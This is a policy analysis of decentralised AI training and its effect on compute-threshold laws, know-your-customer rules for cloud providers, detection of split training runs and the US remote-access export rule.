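- **Folding@home.** Epoch AI puts this project's peak speed at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, about twice the figure Long gives. A hundred days at that speed would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the run that produced GPT-4. But Kryś and colleagues warn that simulating proteins is a very different kind of work from training, so the speeds aren't directly comparable.
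- **Bitcoin.** The network's equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could carry out a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comparison is only about how much investment a decentralised network can attract.

On this basis, Epoch AI thinks decentralised runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold. It says current growth could therefore last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Either way, decentralised runs would reach their limit well before they caught up.

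More recent growth also looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the 20-fold average starts from projects so small that rapid growth was easy.

The forecast depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI points out that even the largest data centres each hold less than 2% of the world's AI chips, and that many chips may sit idle for long periods. The few large companies that own most of them have little reason to lend them to a volunteer network. If thousands of smaller owners held them, some would have spare capacity and might welcome the income. Dispersing ownership could therefore raise the ceiling, which the comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin don't account for.

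A model can be dangerous without being the best in the world, so the gap with the frontier isn't the only thing that matters for oversight. The European Union's 10^25 threshold is 21 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Decentralised runs would cross it in spring 2027 if they grew 20-fold a year, and in early 2028 if they grew fivefold. At those rates, they would reach 10^26 between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. Companies have already trained models with this much compute, so the first decentralised ones probably wouldn't introduce a new danger. But better methods make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute every year, and officials would have fewer ways to deal with whoever had trained the decentralised models.

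A single organisation with enough money wouldn't need volunteers. Rahman simulated this case and found that hardware kept below proposed registration limits could carry out training runs above existing compute thresholds, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. The main uncertainty is that the simulation extrapolates far beyond the model sizes on which anyone has tested these methods.

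### Why large companies gain the most

Google has done much of the published research on low-communication training, even though it has plenty of data centres. Large companies want these methods partly because it is hard to power a big run at one site. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well over 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

Large companies can also pay for much better connections than volunteers can. Nvidia reports that it trained a 340-billion-parameter model on some 3,000 chips split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it got in a single data centre. Nvidia promotes the software it used, but the figure is plausible for two sites with a good link. The industry analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer, says Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its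 data centres with fibre.

Hardware failures give companies that plan very large clusters a reason to use low-communication training even inside one building. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In ordinary training, one failure interrupts the whole cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* estimates that such a cluster would spend only 40% of its time on useful work, even with software that lets it continue without the failed chips. Dividing it into 16 groups that don't wait for one another raises this to 86%. These percentages come from simulated failures, because the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

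Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a company that links sites with a combined 10 gigawatts of power. The linked sites could carry out a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and about 100,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Because big companies can also use decentralized training, improvements in its methods could help small groups train better models but still leave them further behind those companies.

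Training a frontier model across several sites needn't make the company doing it hard to monitor. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even counting all their sites together. Anyone secretly building many smaller sites would still have to buy the chips and connect the sites with a lot of cable. But this argument depends on so few companies owning enough capacity, and it is weaker for dangerous models that need much less compute than frontier models.

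### Reinforcement learning is easier to scatter

Everything so far concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. The machines producing them don't need to exchange anything with one another, and they can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old.

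Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an existing open model. More than 800 machines contributed attempts. Epoch AI reports that producing the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model, so most of the work could be done almost anywhere.

Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although scattering the work may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. Epoch AI thinks the success of that run could lead to larger decentralised runs. That is possible, but it doesn't show that the larger runs would work.

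Even so, reinforcement learning may become a problem sooner than decentralised pre-training. A group that starts from a strong open model doesn't have to do the pre-training itself. It needs only enough compute from scattered chips to add the abilities that the open model lacks, rather than 10^25 FLOP.

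## What happens to compute thresholds when no single owner holds much?

Compute thresholds apply to the total arithmetic that goes into a model, which is the same whoever owns the chips. An organisation that trains a model on chips from a hundred owners therefore has the same legal duties as one that uses its own data centre. Dispersal mainly makes it harder for anyone else to check what the organisation reports. It also makes possible some groups that the laws don't fit very well, either because no member is clearly the developer or because the group is too small to face penalties.

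### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Revenue test for the main duties | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | European Commission's AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | Attorney general | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 2027 |
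| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | Attorney general | Enacted 2026, audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Federal government | October 2023 to January 2025 |

In the EU, the duties fall on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate the training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission of the figure and how they worked it out.

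Besides the main training run, the compute total includes fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including any data it later discards. It excludes evaluations and failed experiments. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is also flexible. A provider whose model is above it can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to prove this and can't use good safeguards as an excuse. The Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it decides the model is capable enough, but it first has to know that the model exists.

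California requires much less warning. The law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers don't have to tell the state that training has begun. They must publish a basic report when they release the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A smaller developer could therefore finish a very large run without telling anyone, as long as it didn't release the model and had no critical safety incident.

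New York and Illinois have largely copied California's law. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), both states give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the audit requirement starts in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large.

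The American executive order required earlier notice than any of these state laws. Companies had to report their plans for training runs above the threshold (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024). But the order was in force too briefly to be tested much. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for stricter regulation, noted only months before the order was revoked that no model had yet passed 10^26 FLOP.

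*Certified Safe* would make developers get a regulator's permission before starting any training run above a large compute threshold, much as American aircraft makers need approval for a new type of plane. Scher and colleagues went further on the threshold in 2025, proposing an international treaty that would set it at 10^24 FLOP. About 290 H100s could do a run of that size in 100 days, and it would take only about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

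### Why the total stays the same

Suppose a hundred owners each contribute 300 H100s to a 100-day run. At 40% utilisation, each owner supplies about 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. But all of these laws apply to the run's total compute, which is just over 10^26 FLOP.

The organisation in charge can calculate the training compute without the owners' records, because it knows how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it was trained on. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 43 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 6 × 400 billion × 43 trillion, or about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. If the organisation prefers to count chips, the European Commission's method lets it average the speeds of different chip types and add up periods in which different numbers of chips took part, which suits a pool whose members come and go.

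In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model between exchanges with other sites, so a developer might argue that the sites performed many small runs instead of one large one. That argument probably fails in the EU, because a developer who averages the parameters of several models must count the compute used to train all of them.

Spreading a training run across several sites can push it over a threshold that it would otherwise have stayed below. Epoch AI estimates that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute, so a model that would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP at one site would take 1.2 × 10^25 across eight, which is above the European threshold.

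### What officials can no longer check

When a developer rents 29,000 H100s from one cloud company, the company's records should roughly match the figure the developer declares. When it uses chips from a hundred owners, each owner's records cover about 1% of the run. Officials would have to know which owners to ask before they could combine their records, and if the developer never declared the run, they wouldn't know there were any records to combine.

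The threshold laws do little to fill this gap. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its formal requests for information about a model go to the model's provider, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. An owner who only contributes chips isn't normally the provider.

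The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (on the 29th according to Mondaq, but on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some went to developers of the most advanced models, and others to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These requests may tell officials a lot about companies they already know, but they can't reveal a developer nobody has heard of.

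Audits have the same limitation, because an auditor under Illinois's SB 315 comes in only once a developer has accepted that the law covers it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move away from relying on what developers report about themselves. That is true of how developers manage risk, since an auditor will check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, but not of whether the law covers them.

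California's legislators seem aware of the problem. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, and one aim is to let outsiders verify who the law covers. So far, the department is only required to make recommendations.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count its parameters, but officials usually have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. Training a model with 400 billion parameters would take about 10^25 FLOP with 4.2 trillion tokens and ten times as much with 42 trillion. Testing the model's abilities might help to rule out the lower figure, but it wouldn't give a precise total.

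Dispersed ownership does help officials in one way, because more people know about the run. If a hundred owners knowingly pooled their chips, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting a run they thought was illegal, the chance that at least one would report it would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. They could report it through the separate tools that the Commission has set up for complaints and for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

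That figure is probably too high for the runs officials should worry about most. People who join a secret project are likely to share its aims, so their decisions to report it aren't independent. Owners who rent out their chips may not know what the chips are doing. California's new whistleblower protections cover employees who manage safety risks, and a loose network of contributors may have no such employees.

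### Who is the developer when nobody is in charge?

The European Commission's guidelines briefly cover joint projects. If a consortium has several contributors develop a model and then puts it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Officials have to decide case by case.

That seems good enough for the decentralised runs so far. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, and somebody had to operate the validator that chose which updates went into Covenant-72B. Contributors to such runs would normally have no more duty to notify the Commission than a cloud company has when its customer trains a model.

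A network with no coordinator would be much harder to deal with. Officials could declare the consortium the provider, but they would still need someone to contact, produce documents and pay the fine. With Long's protocol learning, there would also be no participant with a complete copy of the model to hand over, though officials might still be able to test it through the network like any other user.

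California's definition might help because it covers a person who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which could include someone who launched a network and then stepped back. But that person must also have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A contributor who supplied 1% of the run hasn't done so, and the founder could argue that the contributors used the compute. The law doesn't define "person", so a court might have to decide whether an informal network counts as one.

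Having contributors in several countries causes fewer legal problems than one might expect, because a developer can't escape European or New York law just by using chips elsewhere. The European rules apply to any provider whose model reaches the European market, wherever the provider is based, and a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

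Checking the developer's figures is harder when the chips are spread across borders. If the chips are in twenty countries, the records of what they did are too, and officials may need help from twenty governments, some of which may not want to give it. Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI Commission accused the American executive order of strengthening American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. They also expect countries with young AI industries to be wary of an international scheme led by the United States.

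The European rules have a bigger gap, regardless of who owns the chips. They apply to models that somebody puts on the market as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The Commission also counts some internal uses, such as using a model for work essential to a service for other people. But a group that trained a dangerous model purely for its own use might not be a provider. A volunteer project could also argue that giving a model away wasn't commercial. That argument would be harder to make for a network that pays its contributors, as Long recommends.

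### Groups that are too small to penalise

The revenue tests in the American state laws are a more practical problem, because collectives could easily fall below them. California adds the revenue of a developer's "affiliates" to its own, but only people and companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it are affiliates, so independent contributors to a pool don't qualify. If a hundred companies, each with $100 million in revenue, jointly trained a model through a small non-profit, the non-profit would count as a small developer, even though its contributors earned $10 billion between them.

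The $500 million revenue test is also a poor guide to who can afford a large run. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s takes 100 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. That would cost about $140 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. The leading decentralised training companies had together raised about that much by 2025, by Kryś and colleagues' count. A start-up with no revenue could therefore pay for such a run with investors' money.

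A small developer in California would still have to publish its basic report, disclose incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes penalties for large developers in Illinois too. California's legislators chose to spare smaller companies, while admitting that their models could pose catastrophic risks in future and might need new laws.

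New York's original test would have suited dispersed training better than its current one. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the state also defined a "large" developer by compute before switching to California's revenue test. A collective can use a lot of compute with very little revenue, so it would have been much harder for one to fall below the old threshold.

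The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's maximum for any violation. A $1 million fine is less than 1% of the cost of the $140 million run. The fines seem unlikely to deter anyone who has decided to hide a run of that size, however many owners are involved. For an established company, damage to its reputation probably matters more.

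### Groups that start from someone else's model

Groups that use reinforcement learning to improve an existing open model may also fall outside the rules. The European Commission considers that a group modifying another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the open model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the cut-off would be 10^25 FLOP. A group that added 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would reach only half the cut-off, despite using ten times the compute that trained Covenant-72B.

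The Commission reasons that a large modification can change a model's risks in ways the original developer couldn't have foreseen. That makes sense, but a well-chosen small modification could do the same, particularly if it is meant to add a dangerous ability. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its test and may change its approach.

California's rules have a similar gap. A model's compute total includes its original training and later changes, so a modified frontier model is still a frontier model. But the person who modified it would probably count as a frontier developer only if they had used 10^26 operations themselves.

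These gaps matter more for scattered groups, because reinforcement learning is the kind of training they can do most easily. Dispersal doesn't create the gaps, though, since a company with a single data centre could also benefit from them.

### Does decentralised training defeat thresholds?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks decentralised training could let someone outside the few leading AI companies hide the full size of a run. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI bill in 2024, he argues that thresholds were already becoming less useful as computing got cheaper and models needed less of it. He accepts that thresholds work for getting the leading companies to talk to the government.

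His main example is the vetoed bill's know-your-customer rule, which would have made data centres check customers who used enough compute to train a model above the bill's threshold. A customer who divided a run among several facilities might not reach that level at any of them. Dividing a run so that no part triggers a reporting duty is called compute structuring.

Dividing a training run among facilities can defeat a rule that depends on what is visible at any one of them. If the threshold applies to the developer, however, the developer must still report the whole run. Decentralised training makes that duty easier to ignore without getting caught, which is a serious but separate problem. Better information from chip owners could reduce that problem, but it wouldn't help if dividing a run removed the duty itself.

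Ball didn't know whether developers could split a training run between data centres with different owners, and he thought training on millions of personal devices was unlikely. Separate contributors have since worked together to train a fairly large model, Covenant-72B, but they used about 200 times less compute than the American thresholds.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, defend thresholds as a first filter. They agree that compute doesn't measure danger precisely. Its advantages are that developers can estimate it in advance, that officials can verify it afterwards, and that only expensive projects use enough of it to attract attention. A model that crosses the threshold should get a closer look, such as tests of what it can do, and governments should keep the threshold up to date. (The EU has been slow to do this. In April 2026,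 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission hadn't committed to changing its threshold, although tens of models were about to cross it.)

The argument that thresholds work as a filter is a good answer to people who complain that they catch harmless models. It is a weaker answer to Ball, because officials can only filter the models they know about. When compute ownership is dispersed, developers can still estimate their compute in advance just as well, but officials have a much harder time verifying the estimate.

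Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat the amount of training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen the harm its model caused. This might cover some of the cases the threshold laws miss, and it might make small developers more careful, whatever their revenue. It would be of little use after a catastrophe, when the damage could far exceed what they could pay.

Ball's larger worry is that attempts to control AI will drive its development underground, as happened with drugs. How likely that is depends on what a threshold requires. Notifying the Commission is a small burden for an honest collective, so most would probably do it. A collective that needed permission to train, or that faced a limit of 10^24 FLOP, would have a much stronger reason to hide. A lower threshold would also mean far more possible runs to check. The world's stock of chips at the end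 of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, was enough for about 550 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP but 55,000 runs of 10^24. The strictest thresholds would therefore depend most on the outside checks that dispersed ownership weakens.

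## Can cloud providers know their customers when there are many providers?

If a developer doesn't declare a large training run, the company that rented out the chips may be the only outsider able to notice. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require that company to look. These rules could work fairly well today because few companies can supply enough chips for such a run and few customers can afford them. With hundreds of providers, each could still measure its own customers' use, but somebody would have to recognise the same customer at several providers and add up the total. That gets much harder as the number of providers grows.

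### How the checks would work

The most detailed plan, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), is modelled on banking rules. Banks have to identify their customers, find out who really controls a company, and watch for and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim want the American government to put similar duties on compute providers, but only for their largest customers. They suggest starting at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4.

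A company that rented 30,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour would pay $144 million. Egan and Heim point out that orders this large usually go through a provider's sales staff, so the provider has time to check the customer before granting access. It would ask for the company's registered name and address, proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least a quarter of it. Then it would compare the answers with government registers, and ask what the chips are for and whether the customer plans to rent them out.

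Once the chips are running, the provider keeps count of the compute used, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls "compute accounting". The simplest version needs only the number of chips and the rental time from the bill. At top speed, 30,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so a customer who rented them for that long can't have used more. At 40% utilisation, the figure is about 1.0 × 10^26. The provider can improve on the assumed 40% by measuring how busy the chips are or how much power they draw.

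For customers who start small and keep ordering more, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

The customer's total compute use is an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because developers also use a lot of compute for experiments. Egan and Heim think total use could be two to four times what the final run takes. The customer's 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP might therefore include a final run of between 2.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be above the European threshold but below the American ones. The provider would have to know what the chips were used for to determine the size of the final run.

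In workload classification, the customer declares what kind of work it is doing, and the provider compares this with what it can measure. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines. If the provider saw that pattern from a customer that had declared a different kind of work, it would have good reason to ask questions.

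Egan and Heim would have providers report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. The profile might include customers who are on a sanctions list, have unclear sources of money, or ask for far more compute than the best current models needed. Heim and colleagues add that a provider could withhold the chips until the developer proved it had notified the government of its training run. Providers can already suspend an account or reduce the number of chips it gets, but they can't yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

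### What a provider can and can't see

Most of this relies on information that providers already collect for billing and maintenance. The table is based on the inventory by Heim and colleagues.

| Information | Do providers have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, login locations | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
| Chips ordered and hours used | Yes | The most compute the customer can have used |
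| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether machines are working on the same job, and roughly what kind of job |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | A closer estimate of both |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the customer is training, and on what |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, some large and some small, and learned that the providers often use technical measurements like these to improve their service. Even a customer who rents whole machines and installs all the software uses the provider's network. So taking these measurements is probably not much harder for small providers than for large ones.

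The last row is the most serious gap for safety. A provider can't tell whether a customer is training a model on novels or on the genomes of viruses. Customers might eventually be able to prove such facts through "confidential computing", in which special hardware certifies something about a job while keeping the rest secret, but Heim and colleagues say these methods need more work before anyone can rely on them. For now, officials could use KYC to find a large run and the people behind it, who would then have to explain what they were doing.

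Identity information is weak for a different reason: customers can falsify much of it. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the owners of high-risk customers. Heim and colleagues think compute providers may need to do the same, and consider this manageable because so few customers buy compute on this scale.

Some tests of workload classification have been promising. In one, researchers distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT. But Heim and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly created the test jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Distinguishing kinds of model is also a different task from detecting a large training run that someone wants to hide.

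Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a provider classifies 10,000 jobs, ten of which are large training runs, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That would produce about 500 false alarms. The provider could avoid most of them by checking only the largest jobs, which works well as long as a few providers supply nearly all the big clusters. If a run could be spread over many providers, they would have to check much smaller jobs too, and most of the false alarms would return.

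### The likeness to split bank deposits

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers split large sums into smaller transactions to avoid these reports, a practice known as "structuring" that Congress eventually made a crime. Compute structuring means splitting up a training run for the same purpose.

Egan and Heim describe how regulators left the banking rule unenforced for more than a decade after 1972, and banks mostly ignored it. After the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty in 1985, other banks quickly began to report much more, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. Compute providers and their customers might react the same way, so the lack of evidence that anyone splits training runs today is a poor guide to what would happen under a rule with serious penalties.

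In some ways, compute should be easier to police than cash. The parts of a training run have to end up in one model, so data has to pass between them, whereas each cash deposit is complete in itself. Far fewer people can spend $100 million on chips than have $10,000 in cash. But nobody collects reports from all compute providers the way the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network does from all banks in the United States. The 2024 federal budget gave that office $229 million and 350 staff.

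Heim and colleagues say a single provider can fairly easily spot a run that is spread over its own data centres. By their estimate, a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the reporting threshold is just above the size of existing models, a developer would therefore have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers to keep each one's share below the threshold. They think it would be very hard even to find that many providers with enough chips, let alone to use them all unnoticed.

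This is a good argument in today's market, but it depends on large providers being scarce. A provider that stays just below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP still has to supply nearly 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If the world's 16 million H100-equivalents belonged to owners with 29,000 each, there would be about 550 potential providers, and finding ten of them would be easy.

The estimate also applies only to runs far above the threshold. Companies have already trained models with several times 10^26 FLOP, so a new frontier run would have to use more than ten providers to stay below the American reporting threshold. A run that only matched the best developers' runs from a year or two ago would be much closer to the threshold, so the number of providers needed to avoid reporting would offer much less protection.

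### Could officials detect a split run?

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that a large training run could be detected even if a customer split it among many cloud providers. In the first stage of its method, providers flag any job that might be training, based on its total compute, its speed and the traffic between its machines. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff for total compute might be 10^24 FLOP, so that the filter would still catch parts of a larger run. In the second stage, each customer's flagged jobs are added together across time and providers. If the total compute or the combined speed is too high, officials inspect the customer.

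Seferis and Fist argue for this method step by step but don't test it on real or simulated data. They take most of their assumptions about what providers can do from *Governing Through the Cloud*. Fist is also a main author of that paper, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. Their reasoning is mostly convincing for a market like today's, but several of the assumptions look much weaker in a dispersed market.

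They assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training, and add that the exact number doesn't matter. It doesn't matter for adding up records, which a computer can do as easily for a thousand providers as for ten, but it does matter for other parts of their argument. They accept many false alarms because these would affect so few companies, and they think sharing reports will be easy because so few providers would have to do it. A job of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 290 H100s, and if every owner in the world had that many, the system would need reports from about 55,000 owners.

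If providers compared records directly with each other, ten of them would need 45 connections, and 550 would need about 151,000. A central office avoids this because each provider reports only once. Seferis and Fist would accept either arrangement, but only the central office seems practical when ownership is dispersed.

The central office would also need to recognise a customer who appeared in several providers' reports. Seferis and Fist suggest protecting privacy by replacing legal names with code numbers, which works only if each customer has the same code everywhere. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Neither approach can correct a false identity. Egan and Heim report that shell companies still cause trouble for American financial regulators after decades of customer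 checks by banks, and a provider with 290 chips is unlikely to investigate ownership as thoroughly as a bank does.

Nearly every provider would also have to take part. If 95% of 550 providers sent in reports, about 27 would still be outside the system, and customers with something to hide would have a reason to prefer them. That is more than the ten or so that Heim and colleagues thought would be hard to find. If there were only ten providers, officials could simply call any that failed to report.

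There are legal and political obstacles too. American competition law limits what rival companies can tell one another about their customers. Egan and Heim are somewhat encouraged that the authorities generally accept sharing information about cyberattacks, and they want similar guidance for compute. Seferis and Fist think the main difficulty is getting countries to cooperate. Heim and colleagues warn that some governments might attract business with weaker oversight. They suggest that countries which make advanced chips could supply them only to countries with proper oversight, though they worry that this would hurt the American chip industry. If people spread compute across many countries to prevent one government from controlling it, more governments would have to agree on oversight.

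Seferis and Fist's proposal needs only rough workload classification, which makes that assumption more believable. They want providers to flag anything that could be training and let inspectors investigate. They also argue that a customer can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the compute, speed and traffic that training needs. That argument is less true of traffic than it used to be, since the developers of Covenant-72B reduced training traffic more than 4,000-fold.

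Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandth of the usual traffic would stand out in a frontier run, especially because it would come at regular intervals. They admit that their method would fail if separate parts of a model could be trained with almost no communication, and that small parts would make detection even harder. When they wrote, the examples they knew of had at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has 72 billion, which weakens one reason to doubt that such methods would scale, although nobody has used them for a run anywhere near the frontier.

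Seferis and Fist make another assumption that has little to do with the number of providers. They expect developers to want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. If detection forces a secret run to take three years or more, they consider the world "effectively safe", because other developers will be ahead by then. This is reasonable for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI, but less so for a group that wants one dangerous ability and doesn't care whether its model is the best. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, the group would need only about a twenty-seventh as much after three years, so the thresholds would have to fall too.

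### What American rules require

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American compute providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues explain that the proposal left out American customers because President Biden's executive order already required developers to report their own runs, but that the order didn't specify how anyone would check those reports.

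The department hadn't finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on training, but the identity checks came from a separate order that Trump had signed in 2021 to combat cyberattacks.

The department's next big step was aimed instead at China's access to AI chips. American export rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best ones, but those companies could apparently still rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips as new data centres there sold computing power to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

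Under this rule, exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides too much compute to companies from certain countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the 22 countries in the main group, and the rule also covers Macau. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

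The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips. TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s**

The limit is usually rounded to 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about 386 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. In 100 days they could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The limit is therefore much stricter than any current training threshold. But it depends only on how many chips a customer can use, so a company that rented 1,000 H100s for a week would exceed it regardless of what it used them for.

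Chips at different sites can count together towards the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning separate sites connected to work as one pool. This is a clear improvement on the cluster reporting in Biden's order, which covered one data centre at a time. The definition depends on how the sites work together and apparently not on who owns them, so it might also cover a pool with several owners.

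Adding up what one customer rents from unrelated data centres would be harder. The exporter asks the data centre about its customers, and the data centre asks the customers about their owners. Each chain of questions is separate, so combining the answers would take the sort of central reporting that Seferis and Fist have in mind.

If a foreign data centre can't or won't tell the exporter how it checks its customers, the exporter is presumed to know that the chips are going to a prohibited use, according to both Holland & Knight and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) is milder, calling this a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. The exporter's questions also cover the customers' own customers, since a data centre might rent to a permitted company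 that is training a model for a Chinese one.

This could be a useful model for a world with many owners. Thousands of companies might own data centres, but they would still buy most of their chips from a few sellers, who could refuse to supply any company that doesn't properly check its customers. The rule also applies after the sale. A data centre that later provides too much compute to listed companies needs permission, even if it had nothing to do with importing the chips.

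The rule is limited as a way of finding dangerous training runs, though, because it depends on where a company is from, not on what it is training. A group from an unlisted country could rent 100,000 H100s for a very dangerous project without triggering the rule, while a company from a listed country triggers it by renting 1,000 chips for harmless research. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but the data centre can apply this exemption only if it knows what its customer is doing, which is what providers find hardest to see.

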